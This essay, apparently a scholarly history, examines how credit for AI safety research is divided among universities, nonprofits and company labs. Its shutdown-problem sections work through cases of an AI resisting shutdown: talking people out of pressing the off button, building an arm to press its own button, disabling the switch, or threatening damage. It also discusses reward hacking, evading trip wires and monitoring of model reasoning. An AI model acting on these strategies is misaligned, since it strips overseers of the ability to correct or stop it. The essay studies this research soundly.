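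"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also added ideas that don't appear in Armstrong's post. A machine might learn what counts as a harmful side effect from many different tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture. Designers could also discourage it from gaining too much influence. The paper considered a standard measure of influence called empowerment but found it flawed, because it counts a button that cuts off power to a million homes as a single bit. As a first experiment, the paper proposed having a simulated machine move a block through a room full of vases without telling it to avoid them.

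Armstrong deserves most of the credit for stating the general problem, with Weld and Etzioni as important predecessors. Amodei and colleagues developed it by connecting it to methods that machine-learning researchers could test. In a follow-up post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong noted that Bostrom called the idea "domesticity". Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) then discussed it at greater length in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. That paper lists both FHI and MIRI as Armstrong's affiliations, so crediting by employer is ambiguous even for one author. The manuscript is dated 2015 but appeared as a preprint only later, which is probably why Amodei and colleagues cited the forum post instead.

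Later researchers still used Armstrong's work. In a 2021 interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna used his example involving a bucket of water to explain why a useful measure of impact probably has to take into account what people value.

### The "Futurist Community"

Near the end of their paper, Amodei and colleagues describe several groups doing related work. Under the heading "Futurist Community" they place FHI and MIRI in "a cross-disciplinary group of academics and non-profits" concerned about the long-term effects of AI. They credit FHI with studying how AI systems might learn or carry out people's preferences, and MIRI with studying problems that might arise in very advanced AI, including wireheading, though at "a more philosophical level". They write that they focus instead on experiments with practical problems in modern machine learning.

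This classification groups an Oxford institute with a Berkeley nonprofit because they had similar concerns, regardless of employer, and separates both from a paper by company researchers and doctoral students. As a description of methods it is mostly fair, because neither the institute nor the nonprofit had done much with modern machine-learning systems by then. But "philosophical" is a poor word for MIRI's share, because at least two of the five MIRI papers in the passage are mathematics, though remote from the systems Google was building. One is on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, and the other is on whether a system's predictions converge in the long run when feedback can arrive arbitrarily late.

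The passage also understates some debts. It credits MIRI with work on wireheading, but the paper's own discussion of that problem cites none of the five MIRI papers. The passage's list of FHI's work omits Armstrong's post. The paper's section on reward hacking suggests "variable indifference", making a machine indifferent to certain features of its surroundings, such as how its reward is calculated. Armstrong's 2010 report had proposed something similar, making an AI indifferent to whether people destroy it, but the paper cites that report only in the passage on futurists.

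Several of the authors knew this community well. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), MIRI's director told Karnofsky that "Paul", almost certainly Christiano, was extending a mathematical result from a MIRI workshop and had just presented it at Harvard. Christiano later became an FHI research associate, according to Filan. The 2016 paper's acknowledgements include Toby Ord of FHI, Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Karnofsky. The paper's approach to research differed from the futurists' approach, but some of the same people worked in both ways.

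Amodei and colleagues probably stressed the difference because a paper that seemed to come from FHI or MIRI might have put off the readers they wanted. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House meetings on AI that summer and noticed that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term problems. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei and colleagues cited critics who found talk of superintelligence imprecise, and they agreed that extreme scenarios could lead to needless speculation.

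### An enthusiastic reception

Krakovna called the paper a milestone and singled out low impact as one of its key challenges. Open Philanthropy highly recommended it to anyone who wanted to judge how tractable the risks from advanced AI were or wondered what research it would be most excited to fund. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that four of the authors were its friends and technical advisers, without saying which.

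Neither endorsement was independent. The authors had thanked Krakovna for detailed feedback, and she was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had funded Christiano. Open Philanthropy's disclosure was honest, but the field's largest funder was still praising people who advised it on technical questions. The endorsements show that people who already cared about AI risk liked the paper, but not that it persuaded sceptics.

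Later citations are better evidence of uptake. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which sets out a plan for training AI systems to follow users' intentions, builds on earlier attempts to define the problem, including work by Amodei and colleagues, Russell, Christiano and several MIRI researchers. For these specialists, at least, the 2016 paper had added to MIRI's work without replacing it.

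### Translation or synthesis?

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" can be read as translating outsiders' ideas into terms that machine-learning researchers would accept, or as drawing together problems those researchers already had. Public statements at the time mostly support the second reading. In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that machine-learning researchers had already thought a good deal about most of the problems. OpenAI similarly said that many of them were not new.

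Amodei described both sources in a podcast interview two months later, which the Future of Life Institute published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016). His own concern began with the systems he was building. Speech recognisers that worked well on clear recordings of American speakers did terribly with accents or background noise, and Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas. He found a fair amount of research on such failures, but it was scattered and often tied to particular applications. He had also known the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky "for a while" and found it thought-provoking, but believed researchers should stick for now to the kinds of systems that already existed. He wanted the paper to fill the gap between these two bodies of work.

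His account is more useful than the company announcements because it explains the choices behind the paper. But he was speaking to an organisation that shared Bostrom's concerns, and may have been generous to Bostrom for that reason. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky in its first paragraph, which supports his account.

Whether "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gathered existing research or translated outsiders' ideas depends on the problem. The paper mainly gathered existing research on safe exploration and distributional shift, and Amodei could probably have written those parts if MIRI had never existed. Its treatment of side effects is much closer to translation, because it took a problem Armstrong had posed about superintelligent machines and restated it for a cleaning robot. The section on reward hacking does both. Scalable oversight fits neither description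 well, because the person who brought it to machine learning from a donor-funded blog was also a Berkeley student and a co-author.

Collecting the problems was itself a contribution. *Research priorities*, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, had covered AI safety the year before, but it also dealt with law and economics. Its contributors came from universities, companies and nonprofits. Amodei and colleagues discussed accidents at much greater length and proposed experiments for each problem. They deserve the credit for this whether or not they thought of the problems themselves.

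MIRI's researchers had a stricter standard for what counted as a solution. Taylor et al. (2016), who set out MIRI's own agenda for machine learning, wanted methods that would still work on systems much more capable than today's. They considered a method unsatisfactory in the long run if it depended on the system not discovering some fact. Amodei and colleagues suggested "trip wires", weaknesses that designers plant to catch a machine exploiting them, but admitted that a sufficiently capable machine might recognise a trip wire and avoid it. A trip wire could therefore be useful to a Google engineer and still not meet MIRI's standard.

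*Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a 2018 blog post, similarly questioned the assumption behind research agendas of this kind that solutions for present-day systems will still be relevant when much more powerful ones arrive. If that assumption is wrong, Amodei and colleagues still deserve credit for posing good problems in machine learning, but not for making Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's main worry more precise.

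## Who gets the credit when universities, nonprofits and company labs work together?

The shutdown problem is how to design an AI system that neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause it. It is a simpler case for studying credit than *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose five problems had separate histories. Between 2010 and 2016, researchers at Oxford's FHI, MIRI, Google DeepMind and Berkeley published four papers on it. Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote the earliest alone and co-wrote the next two.

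The worry about controlling intelligent machines is much older than these institutions. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing, then at the University of Manchester, imagined people keeping such machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In his 2008 work on basic drives, Omohundro suggested that this might fail because almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running.

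### Compensating the machine

Armstrong's 2010 report, *Utility indifference*, opens with a person guarding an AI, ready to detonate explosives if it turns against humanity. The explosives might not stop the AI, because it could first take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off, so that it would gain nothing by disarming them and its simplest plan would be to leave them alone.

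He assumed an AI that maximises a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Let *u* be the original number for an outcome. A chance event decides whether the explosives go off. If they don't, the AI keeps *u*. If they do, it uses a corrected number instead:

*v* = *u* − *U*(destroyed) + *U*(spared)

*U*(destroyed) and *U*(spared) are the averages the AI expects in the two cases. Suppose it expects 5 if the explosives go off and 100 if they don't. The correction adds 95 to the first case, so both are worth 100 on average, and the AI has no reason to change the odds of an explosion. The designers need access to the utility function, but they don't have to understand what the AI values or define what would count as turning against them.

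Armstrong proved that the correction works up to the chance event and then listed ways it could go wrong. The event should be something like a quantum measurement, whose odds stay fixed. If the AI worked out that destruction was certain, the formula would divide zero by zero. An AI that rewrites itself might also undermine the correction, for instance by valuing defection more in situations the correction doesn't cover.

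Armstrong also discussed the idea on LessWrong. One alternative was to change the AI's probabilities instead of its utilities, so that it considered the explosion impossible. A commenter on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* objected that a superintelligent machine might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and why. The commenter also suggested passing an AI's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them. That is very close to the randomly erased code in his 2012 post on low-impact machines, so the forum helped develop both ideas.

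Armstrong's five-page report does not name his employer. FHI catalogued it as its Technical Report 2010-1, so his employer was academic but the venue was not.

### Conditions for a shutdown button

In 2014 a group at MIRI tested Armstrong's method against a longer list of requirements. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. Robert Miles, who is not an author of the paper, had suggested the word in May 2014 in reply to a Facebook post by Yudkowsky.

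"Corrigibility" uses a shutdown button as a small model of the larger problem of building machines that accept correction, and sets five conditions. The machine should shut down when somebody presses the button. It should not try to stop people from pressing the button or get them to press it. Any machines it builds should also obey the button. Otherwise, it should do its normal job.

The conditions about preventing and causing a button press are in tension. Suppose the normal job is worth 100 to the machine, shutting down is worth 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. The machine can talk people out of it, which cuts the chance to 10% but takes effort that reduces the job's value to 99. Leaving people alone is worth 50 and talking them out of it is worth 89.1, so the machine interferes. If the designers instead make shutting down worth 200, leaving people alone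 is worth 150, but using the same effort to raise the chance of a press to 90% is worth 189.9. The machine might then do something alarming on purpose so that somebody shuts it down.

Armstrong's compensation balances the two cases. Let *a* be the machine's first action, *U*ₙ its normal goal and *U*ₛ the goal of shutting down safely. If somebody presses the button, the machine scores *U*ₛ plus a correction:

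*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ given no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ given a press, *a*]

E is the expected value. With this correction, every action is worth the same whether or not a press follows, so the machine won't give up even a little value to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when told to, because the correction is fixed by then and only *U*ₛ can still vary.

Soares and colleagues then showed that their version of the method fails three of their five conditions. Because the machine plans as if nobody will press the button, it has no reason to prepare for a press. If it writes software to run heavy construction machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make that machinery stop on command.

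A stranger failure arises when the machine faces a coin toss in which heads is worth 10 to it and tails nothing. If it only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could also build an arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads. Under the correction, a plan's value depends only on what happens without a press, so the plan with the arm is worth 10. The machine therefore builds the arm and arranges its own shutdown after tails. A more powerful machine without access to the button might threaten damage to get the same effect. The machine would also remove an arm that pressed the button after heads, which breaks the condition against preventing a press.

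They noted that Armstrong's own version avoids the failure over building machinery, but that the resulting machine acts as if it held false beliefs and may take bad gambles. They concluded that the shutdown problem was still open and that solving it might require giving up utility functions altogether.

Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, a nonprofit that also supported the research, and Armstrong was the only author at a university. The paper appeared at a workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), listed its own "Friendly AI research team" first and then added Armstrong with the word "also". That order is fair for the conditions and the negative results, which are the paper's main additions, but the method it examined was Armstrong's.

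### Interrupting a machine while it learns

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong moved the problem into reinforcement learning. They imagined a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot gets nothing for those trips, so carrying a box earns only 0.5 on average. It learns to stay indoors, though its owners would prefer it to go out.

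"Safely Interruptible Agents" aims to make a robot learn as if it will never be interrupted again. It treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. Whether this works depends on the robot's learning algorithm.

One common method, Q-learning, estimates an action's value from the reward it brings and the best action available afterwards. Another, Sarsa, instead uses the action the machine actually takes next. Suppose a step brings no immediate reward but leads to a place where carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, and later rewards count for 90% as much. If a person then forces the machine to stop, Q-learning still moves its estimate for the step towards 9, because the best next action was worth 10. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 0 and gradually learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong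 fixed this by making Sarsa use the action it would have chosen without the interruption.

Q-learning needed no changes. Christopher Watkins had introduced it in his 1989 Cambridge doctoral thesis, long before anyone at MIRI or FHI worked on off switches. Leech wondered how often scientists solve safety problems by accident, and this is a small but clear case. Watkins deserves credit for the method, and Orseau and Armstrong deserve credit for defining the property and proving that Q-learning had it.

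The proofs make the demanding assumptions that the reward is correct and that the machine can try every action in every situation again and again. Frequent interruptions would prevent that, so in the theory the machine sometimes ignores the button when a person presses it, and obeys with near certainty only after long experience. The two researchers extended the result to an idealised learner that no real computer could run, but they didn't know whether every learning method could be made safe. They also left open the case of a machine that knows it will be interrupted at two in the morning and ought to prepare.

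The paper lists two affiliations for Armstrong, FHI and MIRI. Press offices and reporters credited these institutions differently. Writing for Oxford, Pickles said in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* that "Oxford academics" were teaming up with the company, though only one of the two authors was at Oxford. MIRI (2016) described a collaboration between Orseau and "Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and MIRI". An article on the World Economic Forum's site, *What if robots decide they want to take control?* (2016), said that a London lab owned by Google had carried out the study with Oxford scientists, and mentioned MIRI only as the website where the paper appeared. It also listed "several others" as authors, though the paper has only two. Newspapers called the idea Google's "big red button".

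### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley (2016) called their model "similar in spirit" to the shutdown problem of Soares and colleagues, but they replaced indifference with uncertainty. As in their earlier work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is.

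The robot has a plan that is worth *u* to the person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. The person knows whether *u* is positive or negative, but the robot has only probabilities. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the person decide.

Suppose *u* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers, a rational person allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

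In general, deferring to a rational person is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], because the person picks the better of *u* and 0. Without the person, the robot has to choose in advance and gets max(E[*u*], 0). Deferring is never worth less than this, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative. Economists know the same result as the rule that free information can't hurt a rational decision-maker, and here the information is whether the person presses the button.

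It matters that the person chooses for a reason. If the off switch worked at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of −2 in the example, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw this as the counterpart of the indifference Soares and colleagues had found.

The result also depends on how good the person's judgement is. Suppose, for simplicity, that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *q*, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 14*q*, which falls below 0 once *q* passes about 43%. A robot that is more confident in its plan tolerates less error. If *u* is +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, acting at once is worth 7 and deferring is worth 9 − 11*q*, so the robot doesn't defer to a person who is wrong more than about 18% of the time. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking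 a toddler to nursery, which should not give its passenger an off switch.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Such a robot would defer more but be worse at choosing plans, and the loss grows with the number of plans available.

All four authors were at Berkeley, and one of them, Pieter Abbeel, was also at OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute, a local research nonprofit. The acknowledgments list CHAI, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the National Science Foundation and the Berkeley Deep Drive Center, which has corporate sponsors. The paper therefore drew on support from donors, a public agency and industry.

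### Objections and a later result

MIRI's team had objected to the uncertainty approach the year before. Soares and colleagues imagined a machine whose goal is to give all humans as much inner satisfaction as possible. It is uncertain whether opiates or stimulants work better, so it watches people to find out. Its programmers are horrified and try to turn it off. The machine resists because its uncertainty is only about how to produce satisfaction, not whether satisfaction is the right goal. In the off-switch game, this corresponds to a robot that assigns no probability to the truth about *u*, or misinterprets what the button means.

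The Berkeley theorem is correct, but it moves the difficulty into the robot's starting beliefs, which programmers also have to get right. This is the strongest reason not to treat the result as a solution. Ryan Carey made the argument more precise in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), with examples in which errors in the list of possible goals remove the robot's reason to obey.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had themselves pointed out another gap. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only way to learn about *u*. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A related worry is that the benefit of deferring disappears as the robot learns. When the robot is certain that *u* is +10, it gains nothing by asking, and even a small chance of human error is a reason not to ask.

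Others criticized the mathematics as too narrow. For its results on imperfect people, the Berkeley team had assumed bell-shaped beliefs and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) analyzes the game for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and calls the earlier assumptions "typically not realistic". Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI, co-wrote it. The work grew out of a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings supported by MIRI, a nonprofit outside academia. Part of the money came from the Australian Research Council, a public agency.

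*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a later Berkeley-linked paper that Stuart Russell co-wrote, drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. It shows that a perfectly helpful robot may then sometimes avoid shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational.

A delivery robot shows how this can happen. Each delivery is worth 10, and driving onto a flooded bridge is worth −20. The robot's route crosses the bridge half the time, which only the robot knows, and the bridge is flooded half the time, which only the person knows. If the robot always asks, the person has to stop it whenever there is a flood, since letting it go would be worth (10 − 20)/2, or −5, on average. Always asking is therefore worth 5 on average. If the robot asks only when its route crosses the bridge, it averages 5 on those deliveries and gets 10 on the rest, or 7.5 overall. So the robot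 does better for the person by sometimes going without permission.

The obvious remedy is to let the robot describe its route. The 2024 analysis confirms that more communication never lowers the best achievable result, but a limited amount can, surprisingly, make the robot defer less often. It cites David Blackwell's 1950s work on comparing sources of information, Carey's paper, and an undated web page on "fully updated deference", the worry about robots that have nothing left to learn. That page was on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed. By 2024, researchers were citing his web writing alongside classical statistics.

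### Credit for the four papers

If every author gets an equal share of the credit, split between affiliations where someone lists several, the universities get 58% for the four papers, MIRI 25% and DeepMind 12.5%. OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute share the remaining 4%. Armstrong accounts for 44% of the authorship, so a large part of the universities' share comes from his work at FHI.

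The total also doesn't show how the contributions differed. Omohundro was the first to explain why machines would resist shutdown, and Armstrong made the first of these attempts at a remedy. MIRI's team did the most to turn the problem into a set of conditions for testing proposals. Orseau and Armstrong connected the problem to learning methods that engineers already used, and the Berkeley group developed a new model of it. At Berkeley, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also helped the earlier research spread by crediting Soares and colleagues with introducing the shutdown problem and bringing that team's work to the attention of ordinary computer scientists.

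The papers' references don't record this history reliably. *Corrigibility* takes its version of indifference from a forthcoming workshop paper, almost certainly the one that Armstrong (2015) published as *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. *Safely Interruptible Agents* also credits Armstrong with the "first stab" at the problem but dates it to 2015, and lists the workshop paper under the title of his 2010 report. *The Off-Switch Game* doesn't cite the 2010 report at all. A historian who relied on these references would date Armstrong's idea five years too late, even though he co-wrote two of the papers. Early technical reports from an Oxford institute can therefore be missing from reference lists, just as early web essays can.

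### How universities and companies share people

When a researcher with a joint appointment lists both institutions, as Abbeel did with Berkeley and OpenAI, each can claim the paper. The byline doesn't show how much of the work he did for either. The same was true of Armstrong, who was affiliated with a university and a nonprofit.

Professors can also take leave, keeping their university post while working somewhere else. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, later went on leave from Berkeley to lead AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Her papers there count as company work by the employer test, although Berkeley trained many of the students she has worked with and still keeps a job for her. Leave moves credit from a university to a company even though the researcher's training hasn't changed and her interests may not have either.

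Doctoral internships move people for shorter periods. A company hires a student for a few months, often over a summer, and its staff supervise a project that may become part of the student's thesis. Some of the resulting papers list the university and mention the company in a footnote, while others list both or only the company. Christiano's part-time work for OpenAI during his doctorate was similar, and the byline of *Concrete Problems* didn't show it.

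Fellowships can completely hide an author's employer. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The only affiliation printed on the paper is MATS, the donor-funded training programme, although Krueger is a professor at Montreal and Field's contact address is at the University of Louisville. A count by printed affiliation would credit neither university.

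Other fellowships keep the university's name and add the donor's. Armstrong's full title at FHI in 2016 was the Alexander Tamas Fellow in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning, and *Safely Interruptible Agents* thanks Tamas, an investor, in its acknowledgements. Public money can work the same way. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of *The Off-Switch Game*, had a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship.

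Companies also pay for university research without employing the researchers. The sponsors of a centre such as Berkeley Deep Drive appear in the acknowledgements at most, so they get no credit under any rule that counts authors. This seems right for priority and development, since funding research is different from coming up with the ideas. But it leaves out a company's influence on which problems a laboratory takes up.

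An researcher's employer affects who decides to publish a paper more than it affects who is listed as an author. Professors generally decide for themselves when a paper is ready. Universities usually insist on keeping that right when a company sponsors the research, though they may let the sponsor read a draft first and remove confidential material. Company researchers normally need permission to publish, and one former OpenAI employee told Ford that communications and legal staff there could take part in the decision. A company can therefore delay a paper its researcher wrote with a professor, even if the university would have released it at once. The professor can sometimes publish without the colleague, but not if the work depends on the company's models or data.

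### Three recent papers

Three recent papers divide credit among far more institutions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Seven of the eight authors came from two nonprofits (Truthful AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk), University College London, Warsaw University of Technology, the University of Toronto and the UK's AI Security Institute. The eighth, Nathan Labenz, was independent. Owain Evans, the senior author, listed both Truthful AI and Berkeley.

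If credit for *Emergent Misalignment* is split equally among its authors, universities get 44%, nonprofits 31%, and the government institute and Labenz 12.5% each. Truthful AI, a nonprofit, probably led the research, since both the first and last authors worked there, but the paper appeared at an academic venue, ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. No company is listed among the affiliations, but OpenAI contributed indirectly, because the main experiments used its model GPT-4o and its service for retraining the model. The two nonprofits depend on donors, who aren't listed either.

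The second paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), argued that people can catch some misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that AI models write out before answering, but that this may not work on future models. Most of its 41 authors worked for companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Others came from the AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. Only Evans and Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, gave a university affiliation.

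If each author gets an equal share of the credit for *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, universities get less than 4%. But Dragan signed it as an employee of Google DeepMind while on leave from Berkeley, and Aleksander Mądry signed for OpenAI while on leave from MIT. Counting both under their universities would more than double the universities' share, but it would still be below 9%, so companies and nonprofits get most of the credit either way.

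With 41 names on the paper, it is also unclear what authorship means. It is a position paper, and some authors were probably included mainly to show that rival laboratories agreed. It separately named a few endorsers who were not authors, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Splitting credit equally among all 41 would give a research director who approved the final draft as much credit as the people who wrote it. If the credit is for uptake, that may even be fair, because engineers at competing companies have good reason to read a paper that senior people at their own companies signed.

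The most prominent recent example is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which warned that AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months, and urged governments to prepare. A summary published on 28 September by GovAI, the nonprofit that began as FHI's governance team, lists Alan Chan and Christoph Winter first, followed by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Andrew Barto, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Hinton, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bengio. It also names Dawn Song, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Hilary Greaves, Anton Korinek and Sam Manning, and covers the rest with "et al." The Romanian news site HotNews.ro, in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, put the total at more than twenty.

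GovAI's summary lists no affiliations or funders, so readers can't use it to divide the credit by institution. Even a list of employers would be hard to interpret, because Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) in the Greek outlet InfoCom. Signing that way normally means that the employer hasn't adopted the signer's views. By that standard, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft should get no institutional credit for the paper.

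Reporters gave the companies credit anyway. In his Axios report *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) named Hinton and described three other authors only by their jobs at OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. He mentioned neither Chan nor Winter. The famous authors did contribute by bringing the paper readers it would not otherwise have had. But someone who knew the paper only from Axios would not learn that its first author was a nonprofit researcher whose team had left Oxford five years earlier.

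## How much AI safety research is academic?

In July 2020, Gavin Leech defended academic research in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* and tried to measure its contribution. He compared two groups of researchers. One group did what he called "EA safety" (after effective altruism), which was work aimed directly at controlling very advanced AI. They worked independently or at organisations such as FHI, MIRI and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. The other group were academic computer scientists whose work on AI might help with safety, whether or not they meant it to. Leech thought that perhaps a third of EA safety took place at universities, but he counted that third as EA and not as academia.

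He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find out how much of their research was relevant, he divided it into capabilities research, which makes systems more able, and short-term safety research, which makes today's systems less likely to fail. The relevant share is

*C* × *CS* × *SL* + *S* × *SL*

*C* is the share of AI research that goes to capabilities, and *S* is the share that goes to short-term safety. *CS* is the share of capabilities research that also helps short-term safety, and *SL* is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with very advanced AI.

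Suppose *C* is 80% and the other three are 10% each. The relevant share is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.8%, or 1,620 of 90,000 academics. Leech assumed that such neighbouring work was 80% less effective than work aimed at the problem, which makes the 1,620 equivalent to 324 focused researchers. The percentages here are illustrative. Leech put his own guesses into an online calculator and told readers to change them before drawing conclusions.

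He collected several head counts for EA safety. A review of work published in 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, and he knew 37 of them to be full-time. An email group run by 80,000 Hours had 400 members, almost all of them junior. If the right number is 110, academia matches EA safety when 0.6% of its AI research is relevant, because one-fifth of 90,000 is 18,000, and 110 is 0.6% of that. The threshold is 0.2% if the right number is 37 and 2.2% if it is 400.

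Academia is so large that even if only a tiny share of its work is relevant, that is still a lot of research. Leech was therefore confident that academia's contribution was notable, and he argued that it was at least the same order of magnitude as EA safety's. But he had little confidence in the model's specific numbers and warned readers not to trust its averages.

### Objections to the estimate

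Most of the criticism was about the discount. A commenter whom others call Buck gave Leech about a 30% chance of being roughly right. He guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work when weighted by value, which would require a discount well above 80%. Leech had listed nine academic ideas from two decades, and Buck named two from EA safety in a single year that seemed more important to him. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones he had happened to come across. He agreed that value was a better measure than head count and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field's contributions that way.

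Another reader wondered how much less useful research becomes when the researcher has never heard of existential risk. The reader thought the loss might be 10% but wouldn't be very surprised if it were 98%. At 98%, each academic counts for a tenth as much as Leech assumed, and the threshold for matching 110 focused researchers rises from 0.6% to 6%.

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours thought the central point was correct but applied to most causes. Another commenter noted that nobody considers animal welfare well staffed just because many academics study animals. If every cause gets similar indirect help, AI safety's rank among causes doesn't change. Leech replied that the absolute amount of help still mattered, because people planning safety research need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them.

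A commenter who was installing AI systems in hospital radiology clinics said Leech had overlooked companies, which have strong commercial reasons to make their products robust. Leech agreed that industry was more significant, though it published only about a tenth as many AI papers as academia. He asked how much industry research went unpublished, but nobody in the discussion could tell him.

His own verdict was that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That is fair if the argument is only that academia's contribution is too large to ignore. But the claim that it roughly equals EA safety's contribution depends on the numbers, and Buck's guess is no less plausible than Leech's.

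### Moving the university third

The classification matters about as much as the discount. Suppose all safety research is worth 100, split equally between neighbouring academic research and EA safety. If a third of EA safety counts as academic, the academic share rises from 50 to about 67. The reclassified work needs no discount, because the people doing it were already working on alignment.

Buck's figure gives academia 30 percent of AI safety research and EA safety 70 percent. Crediting a third of the EA share, about 23 points, to universities raises their share to 53 percent and leaves everyone else with 47 percent.

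| Value of neighbouring academic research | Academic share, as Leech classified it | Academic share with the university third moved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 33% |
| 30% of the total (Buck's figure) | 30% | 53% |
| Equal to EA safety | 50% | 67% |

If the academic share is *a*, adding a third of the remainder raises it to *a* + (1 − *a*)/3, which gives universities a majority whenever *a* is above 25%. So Buck could be right that EA safety did most of the valuable work, even if people at universities also did most of it.

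But the one-third figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that EA safety research at universities is as valuable as EA safety research elsewhere. With Buck's figure, universities no longer have a majority if their share of EA safety is below about 29%. Leech's head counts are also out of date. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of people in technical AI safety, measured in full-time jobs, has grown by 21% a year. At that rate, the number in 2025 would be about 2.6 times the number in 2020.

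### Counting papers

It is easier to count AI safety papers than to measure their value. The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* used a machine-learning model to identify about 45,000 English-language articles on AI safety, security and related concerns from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, the underlying database contained 260 million scholarly articles at the time of the project's first study, and the researchers chose a definition of AI safety that went beyond existential risk.

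The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page ranks organisations by how many articles have at least one author from the organisation. Of the top ten for 2019 to 2024, seven are universities and another is the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Carnegie Mellon is first with 646 articles. The top company, almost certainly Google, is seventh with 363, and Microsoft is tenth with 326. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the top ten companies, the last of which has 76 articles.

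Carnegie Mellon has more articles than Google, but Google has more total citations. Google's articles average 199.5 citations and Carnegie Mellon's average 90.3. Multiplying these averages by the number of articles gives about 72,000 citations for Google and about 58,000 for Carnegie Mellon.

A smaller comparison gives the same result. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared six American universities with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They kept those that also used words such as "safety", "bias", "benchmarking" or "trust", then had a language model remove any that weren't about safety or reliability.

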